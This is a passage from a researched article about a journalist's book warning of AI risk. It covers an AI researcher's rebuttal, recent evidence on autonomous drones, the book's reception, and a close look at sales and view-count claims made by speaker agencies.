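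Wahlster had worked on AI for more than thirty years and said the experience had increased his respect for human intelligence. Machines were already better than people at finding regularities in large amounts of data, but they had hardly any common sense, and their everyday intelligence was below preschool level. No AI system could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He said researchers aimed to assist people, not copy them, and he saw no sign of a superintelligence emerging from the complicated software behind a phone's voice assistant. He blamed much of the fear on popular writers who had no standing among AI researchers. Such writers had also inflated expectations in earlier decades, and in the United States the resulting disappointment had led to deep cuts in research money.

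Parts of this are now outdated. Today's language models are far beyond preschool level at most things people do with words, and they learned much of what Wahlster called common sense from large amounts of data, which he agreed machines were good at handling. His point about assistance doesn't address the kind of argument Tuck makes, because the machine that cleans up the environment is an assistant doing what its owners asked, and they asked for the wrong thing. Wahlster also led an institute that depended on public confidence in AI, although this doesn't make his reasons wrong.

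Wahlster was more worried about practical risks than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. He said that AI systems contain programming errors, that criminals and terrorists can misuse them, and that after a cyberattack a system may behave abnormally for some time before anyone notices. Like Tuck, he thought it dangerous to rely on machines that cannot explain themselves. He wanted self-learning systems to include a component that explains their advice in terms a person can follow, and he opposed handing all decisions to them permanently. In one of his examples, software in a nuclear power station recommends an emergency shutdown. Wahlster said the operator should not carry it out if he cannot understand the explanation at all. The example is odd, because an operator who waits to be convinced might cause an accident.

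Tuck doesn't seem to have answered Wahlster directly. He came closest when WYSO asked him about the *Terminator* films. He said he had a "firewall" in his brain between Hollywood and the facts, then gave the example of the machine with no feelings and a job to do. This is a fair answer to the charge of science fiction, but it doesn't address Wahlster's doubt about whether anyone could build so capable a machine.

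Recent evidence on drones supports Tuck's concern about weapons more than his larger claim. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a test in California in which the YFQ-44A, a drone made by Anduril, located and targeted a simulated threat by itself and launched a real missile under human supervision. The software did nearly everything that leads up to a kill decision, as Tuck had predicted, but the Air Force kept a person in charge of it. In Ukraine, drones cause an estimated 70 percent of casualties on both sides, according to Capaul (2025), in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, an article in a Swiss military journal. Most of these casualties are not due to AI. A typical attack team has three to five soldiers, including at least one pilot, and Capaul writes that AI-based steering had not yet had its full effect at the front. But he lists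 it among the ways to get around electronic jamming, which can cut a drone off from its pilot, so both armies have a strong reason to let the software take over. This evidence does not settle whether an AI system could turn against the people it works for, which Wahlster denied.

### Reception, lectures and a book on war

*Evolution ohne uns* has received little independent comment. A press list from Premium Speakers includes 2016 pieces in *Der Aktionär* and *Diplomatisches Magazin*, a 2017 piece in *Der Kriminalist*, and a 2017 book review in a magazine for Java programmers. *Der Aktionär*, a magazine for investors, belongs to Börsenmedien, which also owns Plassen, so its coverage was hardly disinterested. The review in the programmers' magazine would be the most useful to find, because the magazine's readers know how software works.

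The larger claims about the book's success come from agencies that sell Tuck's lectures. Premium Speakers calls it a bestseller in Germany and says the German defence ministry bought 10,000 copies for the armed forces. London Speaker Bureau makes the same two claims in German. Neither agency names a bestseller list or dates the purchase. An order that large would be remarkable for a journalist's book, and it could account for a good part of the sales on which the bestseller claim is based. The figure remains an advertising claim until the ministry confirms or denies it, which it could easily do.

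The Chinese edition is a little better supported, because it has a named publisher. According to the 2018 podcast notes, it would appear soon, and in July 2019 Antioch College still expected it "in early spring" from Shanghai University Press. Both agencies now say the book has come out in China, but they give no Chinese title or year.

Tuck's talk was widely watched. CSA puts it at 1.5 million views, Antioch College at over 2.5 million at the start of July 2019, and WVXU, a public radio station with no commercial interest in the figure, at more than 2.7 million two weeks later. Premium Speakers and London Speaker Bureau now claim more than five million, in identical wording. That is plausible after several more years online, though neither agency says where the figure comes from. Both also call the lecture a "TED-Talk", but Tuck gave it at a TEDx event, which local organisers run independently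 under TED's name.

His later lectures are much more cheerful than the book. Premium Speakers offers talks by him on how AI saves lives in medicine, reduces pesticide use on farms, helps the police and outperforms stockbrokers. Tuck was already optimistic about some uses of AI in 2019, when he told WYSO that it would transform cancer research. This optimism is consistent with his warning, which assumes that AI works well, since people wouldn't hand over control to machines that worked badly. But the cheerful tone may also reflect his audiences, because health insurers and asset managers hire him and presumably prefer talks about progress to talks about extinction.

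Tuck's hopeful examples need as much checking as his frightening ones. In the medical lecture, he credits a small Canadian data company with detecting Covid-19 four weeks before the World Health Organization. The company, BlueDot, warned its clients on 31 December 2019, the same day the WHO picked up the first reports from Wuhan. The four weeks probably refer to the gap between that warning and 30 January, when the WHO declared an international emergency. Descriptions of LettuceBot, Tuck's favourite farm machine, also vary. On WYSO, it was said to examine a million lettuces an hour and apply fertiliser and insecticide, while Premium Speakers describes a weed-picker that sprays only infected plants and cuts dangerous substances to a thousandth. Its makers in California built it mainly to thin crowded seedlings.

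Tuck's next book was again about Russia. Premium Speakers lists it for sale as *KI und der moderne Krieg: Wie künstliche Intelligenz die russische Armee besiegen kann* ("AI and modern war: how artificial intelligence can defeat the Russian army"), and elsewhere names Econ as the publisher. The title presents AI as a weapon that the right side should use, which is closer to Tuck's thinking in 1986 than in 2016.

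It is less clear whether the war book has come out. London Speaker Bureau dates it to 2023, but the same list dates *Die Computerspione* to 1984, two years before the American original. The bureau's German profile already calls the war book a bestseller. Booksellers often list titles before publication and sometimes keep listing them even if they never appear, so an entry in Econ's catalogue or the German National Library would be better evidence than the agencies' material.
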